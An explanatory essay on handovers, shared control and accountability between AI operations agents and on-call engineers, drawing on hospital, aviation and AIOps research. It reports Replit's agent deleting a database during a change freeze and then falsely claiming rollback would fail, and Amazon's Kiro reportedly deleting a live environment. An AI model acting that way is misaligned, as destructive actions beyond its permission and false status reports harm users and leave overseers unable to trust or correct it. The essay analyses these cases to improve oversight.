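The best data on handovers come from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift. One format they use is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared nine hospitals before and after they introduced I-PASS along with training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep staff using it. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. The spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient, almost the same as before. At the checkout, about 25 orders would be lost during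 a conversation of that length, but a good briefing can easily save more.

Unpreventable harm barely changed, which suggests the hospitals had not simply begun to treat healthier patients. Still, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other improvements made at the same time, and the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the training. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

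A larger study by Starmer, Spector and colleagues, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, followed 2,735 junior doctors in 32 hospitals and reached a similar result. Harmful events that the doctors blamed on handovers fell by 47%. Receivers repeated the main points in 83% of spoken handovers, up from 31%. But the doctors knew about the programme, which may have affected what they reported.

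PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* summarises a stricter test, a randomised trial in intensive care units, with less encouraging results. Staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but patients did not leave sooner or spend less time on ventilators. These measures can miss safety improvements, since a doctor can avoid a serious mistake without shortening anyone's stay.

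A set format seems to make people pass on more of the important information without taking much longer, but its effect on outcomes is less certain. All of these handovers were between people. When an agent hands over to an engineer, the receiver's summary is probably the most useful part to copy, because it shows what the engineer has misunderstood while the agent can still correct it.

### From agent to person

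When Google's AI Operator calls an engineer, it also posts its whole investigation history in the company's incident system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say this lets the engineer continue the investigation instead of starting over. They do not report how much time this saves or how often engineers repeat the work.

The engineer needs a short message first, with links to the details. A full history is valuable for a later review but hard to read during an incident at 02:20, because an agent can run dozens of searches in ten minutes and most of them find nothing. The message should link each finding to its source data, as Google's AI Alert does when it adds information to alerts.

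The agent should write only part of the handover message from its own notes, because if it has misunderstood the incident, its summary will probably contain the same mistake. Software can fill in what the agent changed, when, and what is still running. Google's gateway, the program that checks and carries out agents' changes, already tracks long-running actions and queries the affected systems to find out whether each one succeeded. The agent then has to supply only its interpretation, which the engineer should question anyway.

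Replit's deleted database illustrates why. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit's agent to build the app that the database belonged to. The database was deleted during a freeze that was supposed to prevent all changes (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr counted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles in it. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work in this case.

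That was wrong. The rollback worked and Lemkin got the data back, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. He might have found this out sooner from the product's own description, which The Stack quotes as saying that a rollback includes "any database changes". The passage refers to the development environment, so it did not guarantee that a rollback would restore a live database, but it was a good reason to try. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from the agent.

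The false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because someone who believed it might have rebuilt the records by hand or overwritten the copy that could still be used to restore them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. Those changes make another deletion less likely, but they don't prevent the agent from giving another false report.

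The agent also said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. An engineer should treat this explanation as cautiously as the claim about rollback, because a sensible explanation may just be text that fits the question. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that displayed reasoning helps people oversee an agent only if it faithfully reflects the process that produced the action.

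An engineer who takes over an outage doesn't have time to check everything the agent reported. The claims most worth checking are those that rule out a repair, such as "the backup is gone", and those that say a job is finished. The engineer should check them against a source other than the agent, such as the list of backups or a test payment, and the check should be harmless. Restoring a backup over the live database would test whether the backup works but might erase newer orders, so the engineer should restore it to a separate database first.

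### From person to agent

Suppose an engineer has repaired the checkout by 02:30 and payments are still working at 03:00. The engineer would like to go back to bed and leave the agent watching. "Keep an eye on it" is a poor handover, because the agent could take it as permission to restart servers or close the incident. A better one states the scope, the time limit and the forbidden actions:

> Watch checkout payments until 08:00. You may read logs, add notes to the incident and propose repairs. Do not change the live service or close the incident. Page me if more than 2% of payments fail for three minutes.

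The agent's permissions have to match these words. Google gives agents only the permissions a task requires, and only when they need them. The checkout team could give the agent read access that ends at 08:00.

Someone also needs to take over when the agent's time limit ends. If its access runs out while everyone is asleep, nobody is watching the service. The paging system should call the next engineer at 08:00, and the agent should keep its read access until that person accepts the handover.

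People also leave worse records than agents do. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, traces of what responders did are often scattered across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. Google has built a system that assembles these traces into a timeline, mainly so its agents can learn from past incidents. A live version might help brief an agent, but it would miss anything the engineer did without leaving a trace.

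The most dangerous thing to leave out of a handover is probably a temporary change. Suppose the engineer has switched off automatic restarts to preserve a faulty server's state while examining it. An agent that hasn't been told may report the missing restarts as a new fault, or turn them back on if it has permission. In Google's incident teams, one role includes tracking how the system differs from normal so that someone can restore it later. The engineer should give the agent a list of these differences, with the reason for each.

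Before the engineer leaves, the agent should pass a test rather than just reply that it accepts the handover. It can read the latest payment figures, send a test page and repeat the limits on what it may do. Repeating the limits helps catch a missing instruction, but it is weak evidence that the agent will obey them. The engineer stays on call as the named backup and is still responsible for responding after going back to bed.

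### Emergency takeover

Sometimes there is no time for a briefing before a handover. The FAA tells flight instructors to take the controls, calmly announce "I have the flight controls", and make the student let go. A frightened student can be very strong, and if two people pull in different directions, neither may be in control. An engineer who starts repairing a service while an agent is still changing it has much the same problem, so the engineer should stop the agent first.

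Google's Red Button does this for every agent at once. Each of its three functions suits a different problem:

- Pausing all actions in progress is for harm that is happening now.
- Blocking new actions lets the present ones finish, which is better when the current change is safe but the next one may not be.
- Withdrawing L3 lets agents keep investigating and proposing changes for people to approve.

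Google built the button for catastrophic, complex outages. Using it for a single bad repair would also stop agents that are fixing other services. A team therefore also needs a smaller switch that can stop one agent or all agent work on one incident.

Stopping the agent does not put anyone else in charge of the repair. Feng and colleagues, who examined 22 agent systems, distinguish interruption, where a person pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the person takes control of the task or its surroundings. After an interruption, the service may still be broken and nobody may be working on it. Whoever stops the agent should immediately say either "I have the checkout" or "I have stopped the agent, and the checkout needs an owner."

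Stopping an agent can also leave a change half finished. Suppose the agent is restoring the old setting on twelve servers, one at a time, and an engineer stops it after the sixth. If the old setting is the right one, about half of all payments now succeed. An engineer who doesn't know that only six servers were changed may see intermittent failures and start looking for a network problem.

Feng and colleagues list several possible responses to an action in progress, including aborting it immediately, finishing the current step and rolling back afterwards. The right choice depends on the action, so the team should make it in advance and build it into each tool:

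| Action under way | What a stop should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the logs | End it immediately | The search has changed nothing |
| Restoring a setting, server by server | Finish the current server, then hold | A server with half its settings may not start |
| Moving traffic to another data centre | Hold the present split | Sending everyone back at once could overload the first data centre |
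| Refunding failed payments | End it immediately and save the list of completed refunds | Starting again from the top would refund some customers twice |
| Deleting a database | End it immediately, then check what is left | Every further second may destroy more |

Disabling the agent's account is a crude substitute for these rules because it prevents new commands but doesn't stop those the cloud provider has already accepted. A deletion might continue for several minutes after the agent has lost access. The engineer should look for running operations in the cloud provider's console and cancel them there.

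After the emergency stop, the engineer still has to complete the rest of the handover, but in a different order. They take control first, then read the list of recent changes, and ask the agent for its account once the immediate danger is over. Teams should rehearse this because it is hard to do well for the first time at night.

### A handover message for the checkout

Suppose the configuration change at 01:58 altered two things: how long the checkout waits for the payment provider, and the certificate, a file that proves the shop's identity to that provider. The agent has permission to restore the waiting time but not the certificate. It restores the waiting time and nothing improves. The second engineer, Ruth, gets the page at 02:10 and has logged in by 02:18, when the agent sends this message:

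| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| Condition | Customers can fill a basket but cannot pay. Every payment since 02:00 has failed, a loss of about 180 orders. There is no improvement. |
| Tried | 02:06: the agent restored the old waiting time on all 12 servers. Payments were still failing at 02:12. 02:13: the agent moved 10% of checkout traffic to data centre B. Payments fail there too. |
| Still in effect | The old waiting time is in place, and 10% of traffic still goes to data centre B. The gateway shows no change in progress. One log search is running. |
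| Evidence | In both data centres, the logs show the payment provider rejecting the shop's certificate. The 01:58 change replaced that certificate. The provider's status page showed no fault at 02:15. Links to all three are in the incident document. |
| Guess | The new certificate is the wrong one. The agent cannot open the certificate store, so it has not checked. A fault at the provider would also fit. |
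| Suggested next step | Check the new certificate and, if it is wrong, restore the old one. If that fails, call the provider. When payments resume, look for customers who have paid twice. |
| Permissions | Ruth should have access to the certificate store. Please open it now to confirm. When Ruth accepts, the agent loses permission to change the checkout and keeps read access. |
| Acceptance | Ruth, please reply with the main points, your first action and "I have the checkout". Until then, the agent will keep watching and change nothing. If there is no reply by 02:23, it will page the head of the checkout team. |
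| Afterwards | The agent will announce the new owner and remain available to search logs and answer questions. |

Ruth opens the certificate store, checks the gateway's list for running changes and makes a test payment, which fails with the same certificate error. She replies, "Payments are down in both data centres, the old waiting time is back, and a tenth of our traffic is in B. I'm checking the certificate first. I have the checkout." The agent then loses permission to make changes, and a notice appears in the team's channel and at the top of the incident document: "02:20 Ruth owns the checkout incident. The checkout agent has read access only."

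## How shared control goes wrong during an incident

Once Ruth had accepted the checkout at 02:20, the agent could no longer change it, so she and the agent could not undo each other's work. Shared ownership does not separate them this way, because the agent can still make some repairs while an engineer directs the response. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, warn that repairs may come late or work against each other if it is unclear whether the engineer or the agent is in charge. They list this among the problems that still need research.

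There is little direct evidence so far on how shared control between people and AI agents goes wrong during an incident. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 operations systems built on language models. Fourteen only advise a person, six investigate but can't change anything, and two can change the service. Neither of those two has been tested in a controlled comparison of outcomes on a live service. Most of the evidence therefore comes from agents working with other agents, from older automation, and from hospitals, cars and aircraft.

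### Conflicting actions

Suppose Ruth restores the old certificate on all 12 checkout servers while the agent still has permission to correct settings. The agent compares the servers with the approved configuration, finds the mismatch, and reinstalls the new certificate. Payments fail, Ruth restores the old certificate again, and the agent replaces it again. A reader's comment on Lorin Hochstein's essay *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) predicts this kind of endless loop when an agent changes things without telling anyone.

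A conflict can also do damage when nobody undoes anyone else's work. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents at once on a live Kubernetes cluster, where a faulty release had put the wrong software on three services. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary (a copy that will later take a small share of live traffic) for one of the three.

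Agent A began by listing the affected services. At 4.5 seconds, B checked which software version its service was running. It was still the wrong one, and at 6.1 seconds B built the canary from it. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list, which it had made before the canary existed. Both agents reported success. A noticed the canary in its final check but decided that it was outside the task. The canary had no traffic yet, so no alarm went off, and the bad version would have reached customers at the next release.

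Both agents did their tasks as instructed. If they had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the right software. An engineer could easily end up in B's position, for example by copying a server's settings while an agent is halfway through repairing them.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a far more damaging conflict between two pieces of ordinary automation in October 2025. One program regularly writes a new plan for directing customers to DynamoDB, a database service. Three copies of a second program install these plans. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in place.

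One copy became unusually slow. While it was working, another copy installed a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote that plan with its own, because its check was out of date. The faster copy's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, and with it every network address for the service in that region. The automation could not repair this, so engineers restored the addresses by hand, after more than two and a half hours. Other services had problems until the next afternoon.

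People also act on outdated information when they are interrupted. An engineer might read the checkout settings at 02:20, take a call from an executive, and enter the fix at 02:35, after the agent has changed something else.

### Locks, version checks and a single gateway

A lock gives one party the exclusive right to change something until that party releases it. Databases usually hold locks for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while it reasons. Agents also tend to read widely, so a system that locks everything an agent has read will block a lot of other work. If two agents each hold a lock the other needs, neither can continue, which is called a deadlock.

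Lyu and colleagues tested strict locking on ten sets of tasks in which agents competed for the same resources. Deadlocks occurred 0.81 times per trial, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as when taking turns. Without any coordination, the agents were fast but passed just 13% of trials.

A single lock on the checkout's configuration would be much simpler, and would have stopped the agent from reinstalling the certificate. But Ruth might take the lock and then lose her connection, leaving nobody able to make the repair, so the lock should expire after a few minutes. A slow engineer or agent may still send a command after losing the lock. The system therefore needs to check again that the command is still valid when it makes the change, which AWS's automation did not do.

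*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a way to make that check for files. Each file has a version number that rises with every change. Before writing to a file, an agent must state the version it read. If the file has changed since then, the system rejects the write and returns the current contents with the differences marked. It also reserves the file briefly for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't keep spoiling each other's changes. With the same check, Ruth would learn before overwriting a setting that the agent had changed it.

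This method would probably have missed the canary problem, because nobody had yet repaired the service when agent B copied it. Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, handles such cases by notifying an agent when something it has already read changes. The agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. Each tool also records in advance how to reverse its changes. CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness that agents achieved by taking turns, and was 1.4 times as fast.

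In only 5% of trials, agents running on a cheap model misjudged whether a notification mattered. But all the participants were agents, and an engineer in the middle of an outage may not cope with a stream of notifications. Some actions also can't be reversed, such as telling 10,000 customers that their orders have failed.

Sending every change through one gateway is probably easier to operate. Google already does this for its agents. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, engineers who shift traffic through Google's AI command-line tool also have to pass a central safety check. *OpenKedge* (2026) proposes a broader version, in which people, agents and older programs all submit their intended changes. A fixed procedure compares the changes before any takes effect, and would catch conflicts such as one request to move all traffic to data centre B and another to shut B down.

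A gateway can only compare the changes it receives. In an emergency, an engineer may bypass it by logging in to a server directly, perhaps because the gateway failed in the same outage. The team should allow this, but the bypass should automatically suspend the agent's permission to change that service. Otherwise the agent may treat the engineer's repair as a fault.

The opposite problem is that each side waits for the other. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for teams of coding agents, acknowledges that an agent pauses whenever it consults a person, and that an absent person can hold up a whole stage of the work. Even when both are present, the agent may be waiting for Ruth to approve a repair while Ruth, who has seen the words "checkout agent: in progress", waits for the agent to finish. Each proposal should therefore name who acts next.

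Responders can recognise a conflict when a repair works briefly and is then undone, or when a graph swings up and down at regular intervals. Later in the AWS outage, health checks on some traffic-routing machines kept alternating between pass and fail, so the automation kept removing working machines and putting them back. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers ended it at 9:36 by switching off the automatic removal. The signs of mutual waiting are that customers still can't pay, the list of recent changes has been empty for several minutes, and nobody can say what will happen next.

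### Different pictures of the incident

An engineer and an agent can take turns perfectly and still work against each other if they disagree about what is happening. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2005) uses the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share when their work depends on one another. The paper pays particular attention to cases in which one person wrongly assumes that another knows something, and both carry on, unaware of the mistake, until the result surprises them.

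The 01:58 change to the checkout altered both the waiting time and the certificate. After restoring the old certificate, Ruth might write, "I've put the old setting back." Her message would be true, but the agent could think she meant the waiting time, which it had restored itself at 02:06, and wrongly conclude that the certificate still needed fixing.

Klein, Woods and colleagues had applied similar ideas to machines a year earlier, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004). They argued that a machine on a team has to be predictable to its teammates, accept direction and help maintain common ground. Today's agents accept direction fairly well, since engineers can steer AI Operator as it works, but Hochstein's worries about capable agents suggest that they do worse on predictability.

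Responders have to work continuously to maintain common ground. Hochstein argues that the AI tools on sale in early 2026 tried to diagnose and repair failures but did not try to maintain common ground. An agent can give a useful summary to an engineer who has just joined, but only when the engineer asks, and the summary soon goes out of date. A good human incident manager notices who is confused or duplicating work and steps in without being asked. To do the same, an AI incident manager would need some idea of what each responder currently believes.

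More messages from the agent won't necessarily help. Beth Adele Long told Salter that assessing an AI's "wall of text" during an incident takes much more effort than assessing a colleague's short statement. Engineers know which colleagues understand the system and which are often wrong but always confident. They have less basis for judging an agent, which may state a guess as fluently as a fact.

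An agent can also start work on an incident with outdated information. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a field study in which an agent asked eight on-call engineers to update their runbook, the team's written instructions for handling incidents. Their company expected such updates but did not enforce them, and the engineers reasonably put live problems first. As a result, an agent may rely on instructions for a service that has since changed.

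### Do teams of agents avoid tunnel vision?

Responders can also share a wrong understanding of the incident. Fixation, or tunnel vision, means continuing to pursue one explanation when the evidence no longer supports it. Claude's repeated requests for more servers when Anthropic's cache had broken look like an example. Hochstein is convinced that no single agent will ever escape fixation completely. Because a company has to recover from every incident, he concludes that it will eventually need several responders with different perspectives, whether people, agents or both.

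In *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models*, Liu (2024) tested how to organise such a team, using a card game that companies play to train security staff. Five agents had ten turns to uncover the four hidden stages of an attack. On each turn they chose an investigation method and rolled a 20-sided die, normally needing 11 or more for it to work. Some teams had a leader, some decided together, and the hybrid teams mixed experts with beginners. In each case the agents were either generalists or specialists in areas such as network traffic.

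*AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025) repeated the experiment with somewhat different rules and added two teams whose members were told to challenge one another. It also tested whether teams did better if they could look up information after a failed attempt, either in technical web pages or in invented news stories about attacks.

| Team of five agents | Liu: wins in 20 games | Liu and Anwar: wins in 30 games | The same, with news stories |
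|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists with a leader | 14 | 6 | 18 |
| Specialists with a leader | 13 | 9 | 19 |
| Generalists without a leader | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Specialists without a leader | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| Generalist experts and beginners | 14 | 7 | 13 |
| Specialist experts and beginners | 13 | 9 | 21 |
| Generalists who challenge one another | Not tested | 7 | 14 |
| Specialists who challenge one another | Not tested | 9 | 16 |

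Liu credits clear leadership for some of the best results in the first experiment, but the best and worst teams were only two wins apart. In the second experiment, when teams had no extra information, the generalists without a leader came first and those with one came last. Differences this small could easily be luck, especially in a game that depends on dice. Telling agents to challenge one another made no clear difference either, so these results don't support adding a critic as a remedy for fixation.

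Information mattered much more than whether the agents had an AI leader. Across all eight teams, the agents won 27% of games without the information, 44% with the technical pages and 54% with the news stories. The stories may have helped partly because the researchers modelled them on the game. Still, a team setting up an agent would probably gain more from giving it good records of past incidents than from deciding whether it should have an AI leader.

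*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that extra coordination soon stops improving results. Teams that combined a central coordinator with direct discussion between agents had a coordination overhead of 515%, compared with 285% for teams that had only the coordinator, but the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in their results. Some checking was still useful, because agents that worked entirely separately did not correct one another's errors.

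None of these experiments included a person, so they can't show whether an engineer would notice an agent's tunnel vision. Both card-game studies also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Still, the experiments give a reason to doubt that adding more agents to a call will prevent tunnel vision.

The clearest sign of lost common ground is surprise, such as a responder asking, "Why is traffic still going to data centre B?" A 30-second pause is worthwhile when this happens, because the surprised person has probably missed an important change. The commander can also check before anyone is surprised by separately asking the engineer and the agent how customers are affected, what the most likely cause is and what was changed last. If their answers differ, the commander should use the monitoring data and the list of changes to resolve the difference before anyone makes another repair.

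Responders are showing signs of fixation when they keep the same theory even though every test of it has failed. After two failed repairs based on the same explanation, it makes sense to ask what evidence would disprove that explanation and to have somebody look for it.

### Following the agent's wrong diagnosis

Engineers may also abandon a correct view of the incident because the agent disagrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting contradictory information. People may act on a system's bad advice, or miss a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

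The results of a 2025 nursing study by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods match Long's claim that bad AI predictions hurt people more than good ones help. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

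*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study of how well participants' ratings of concern separated emergency patients from the others. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A loss of 100% would mean that participants were no more worried about the emergency patients than about the others, and a larger loss would mean that they were more worried about the others.

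If a very good AI prediction improves performance by 60% and a very bad one reduces it by 108%, the midpoints of their ranges, it takes almost two very good predictions to offset each very bad one. Most predictions fall between these extremes, so a team can't use this ratio as a target for its own agent. But a team that looks only at the average could miss some very harmful cases.

The AI's misleading predictions did the most damage in cases that nurses handled easily on their own. Adding notes about the patient's data barely helped, even when the data did not support the prediction. Engineers may likewise miss an agent's mistakes even when it displays its evidence. A team also can't rely on its most senior people to catch them, because Morey, Rayo and Woods say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its errors.

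A similar trial with security staff had more encouraging results overall. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups, each with a queue of 25 emails to judge. One group worked without AI, another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the third did not know that the agent had sorted its queue.

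The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono changed some of its verdicts to see how the analysts would react. The table shows how often analysts in the first two groups reached the right or wrong answer:

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' result | Without AI | With the agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Identified it as malicious | 82% | 88% |
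| Harmless, correctly cleared | Identified it as harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Judged it malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Missed the attack | 17% | 46% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were much more willing to accept an all-clear than a warning. They spent longer on malicious emails than analysts who didn't see the verdicts, and the small differences between the groups on flagged emails could be chance. They had been told that 95% of all-clears were right, so trusting them was understandable, but it led them to miss nearly half of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared. The order of the queue may explain part of the difference, since these analysts saw all the flagged emails first.

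The all-clears also saved unnecessary work. Each queue contained 19 harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, and the share that analysts also judged harmless rose from 65% to 86%. Each analyst therefore raised about four fewer false alarms but also missed 0.29 more attacks on average, or roughly 14 false alarms avoided for each extra attack missed. That trade is worthwhile if a missed attack leads to one stolen mailing list, but not if it lets the attacker reach the shop's payment server.

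Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts shouldn't spend time reviewing emails the agent has cleared. Under that arrangement, with the agent's real verdicts on the original emails, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The same result means a company can't count a person's quick review of an all-clear as a strong safeguard. If a missed attack would be disastrous, the company needs another way to catch it, such as an independent detector or a sample that analysts check without seeing the agent's verdict.

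Better agents could make careful checking less common. Harvard D3 describes research by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a visibly flawed AI spent more time on each application and verified its claims. Recruiters with a better AI worked faster and delegated more to it. Dell'Acqua does not recommend giving people worse tools. A team that measured how well its engineers caught errors from an older agent shouldn't assume they will do as well with a better one.

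These results may not transfer fully to software incidents. The nurses and analysts judged fixed cases, whereas an engineer who approves the wrong repair usually finds out within minutes that payments are still failing. This quick feedback should limit the harm from many wrong diagnoses if the repair is reversible. It protects much less against a wrong all-clear, because nobody attempts a repair that could fail and expose the mistake. Conclusions such as "no sign of an attack" and "this alert is noise" therefore deserve more suspicion than a recommendation such as "restore this setting".

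One sign of misplaced reliance is that someone approves the agent's proposal faster than anyone could have read it. Another is that an engineer can repeat the agent's explanation but can't point to a graph or log that supports it. When several people are on the call, the commander can ask one of them to investigate without reading the agent's diagnosis. A lone engineer at 02:20 could spend a minute looking at the errors before reading the diagnosis, though the shop would lose about ten orders in that time.

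### People who are not ready to take over

Even an engineer who doubts the agent may be unable to do the job without it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem, mainly in industrial plants such as chemical works. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets less practice at ordinary work but must still step in when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill.

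Bainbridge also pointed out that people are poor at watching a system that hardly ever fails. Even a motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when very little happens. Ironically, the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training people, because they rarely get to practise.

Nobody expects an on-call engineer to watch a screen all night, so failing attention matters less for them than for Bainbridge's operator or for someone supervising an agent through a long series of routine repairs. An engineer woken by an incident instead has to work out from scratch what is happening and what the agent has already done.

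Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers needed from about 2 to 26 seconds, and typically took longer if they had been reading. The slowest drivers took many times longer than the typical one, so an average would be a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give.

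A driver who takes over from automation may appear to be in control well before driving normally again. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the handover.

Drivers' takeover times don't carry over to software. A driver is already in the seat and can see the road, while an engineer may have to wake up, log in and work out which of several hundred services has failed. But the engineer can often stop all changes for a few minutes, and a driver on a motorway has no equivalent. The distinction between responding and being ready is still useful. Ruth got the page at 02:10 and accepted the incident at 02:20, but a team should also record when she made her first useful decision. If it measures only how quickly engineers acknowledge a page, it will think they are ready sooner than they are.

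### Should engineers keep their manual skills?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that if agents handle routine incidents, engineers should deliberately preserve the skills they will need for non-routine ones. Google takes nearly the opposite view. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that, as AI takes over low-level mitigation, trying "to artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They want engineers to become "architects of AI safety", who set limits on agents, prepare the data for testing them and govern what they do.

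There is a good argument for letting engineers' manual repair skills fade. Google expects AI to multiply the amount of code its engineers produce, and people can't handle a matching increase in incidents by typing commands. Few companies would want engineers to spend hours practising a repair that an agent does well every time. Older technologies have made skills obsolete too. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, told Scientific American that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, a loss that many drivers accept.

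But there is some evidence that the loss can extend to skills people still need. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

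AI help may make it harder for software developers to acquire skills in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is close to what an engineer does in an incident. However, the study covered a single short task and did not test whether experienced engineers forget what they already know.

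Kevin Crowston, who studies how AI changes the way developers learn, told Scientific American that they can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves. A manager who looks only at results would not notice that the skills were missing until the AI was unavailable or wrong.

The danger may be greatest when an agent is generally reliable but inconsistent. Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay* describes a working paper by Alva Taylor, Rob Shumsky and James Siderius that identifies this risk: people stop practising, though they still have to catch the AI's failures. Many operations agents now roughly fit this description.

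A study of pilots helps show which skills are worth preserving. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, though many rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do when an instrument failed.

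If the same is true of engineers, Google is partly right. An engineer probably doesn't need to remember the exact command for moving traffic, because an agent or a written procedure can supply it, but does need to recognise when the agent's explanation doesn't fit the traffic graph. Google relies on this ability, since people still get the incidents that AI Operator can't explain. Its best test data also comes from human experts who verify which repair was correct, and someone who has never diagnosed a difficult outage would struggle to do that well.

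The AWS outage shows what work may remain for people. After engineers had restored DynamoDB's addresses by hand, a separate system that manages AWS's physical servers became so overloaded that it could not recover on its own. The engineers had no established procedure for this, so they tried several measures before limiting the incoming work and restarting selected machines. The system had recovered by 5:28 a.m. A more capable agent might have found the same fix, but a company can't rely on that when its automation is part of the failure.

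Software can change faster than a patient's bowel or an aircraft. A checkout service may change several times a day, so an engineer's knowledge of it goes out of date even without AI. Preserving old repair routines would be a waste, but engineers need regular contact with the current system. They used to get much of that contact by writing its code. As agents write more of the code, the team that owns a service may no longer know it well enough to justify being paged.

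In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Prasanna Tambe suggests a simple remedy, taking away people's AI access from time to time. An operations team could have engineers diagnose some minor incidents before they see the agent's answer, or run practice drills. Minor incidents suit unaided work better because customers lose little if it takes longer. Engineers should still be able to use the agent for anything serious.

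If nobody on the rota has diagnosed an incident without the agent for several months, the team has early warning that its engineers are losing the skill. During an incident, the loss shows when an engineer accepts control and then asks the agent what to do first, or can't say what the service's graphs look like on a normal night. The commander should then call in someone who knows the service without waiting for the engineer to ask, because people who have lost the skill may not realize it.

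## Who answers for the outcome

In December 2025, some AWS customers in mainland China lost the use of Cost Explorer, which shows what they spend on Amazon's cloud. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused the disruption. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

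Amazon replied that user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", was the cause, not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

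The two accounts agree that an engineer was using Kiro, that the engineer's access was too broad, and that Amazon afterwards made a second engineer's review mandatory for access to live systems. They disagree about whether Kiro was a cause of the December disruption, and about a second outage, which Amazon employees linked to another of the company's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In its published statement, Amazon does not say how long the December disruption lasted or mention the deletion.

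Much of the argument goes away once the question is more specific:

| Question | Answer | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Kiro, using the permissions of the engineer who ran it | The deletion rests on the newspaper's sources; Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved |
| Who granted the access? | Whoever configured the engineer's role | Both accounts say the access was too broad; Amazon's statement does not say who configured it |
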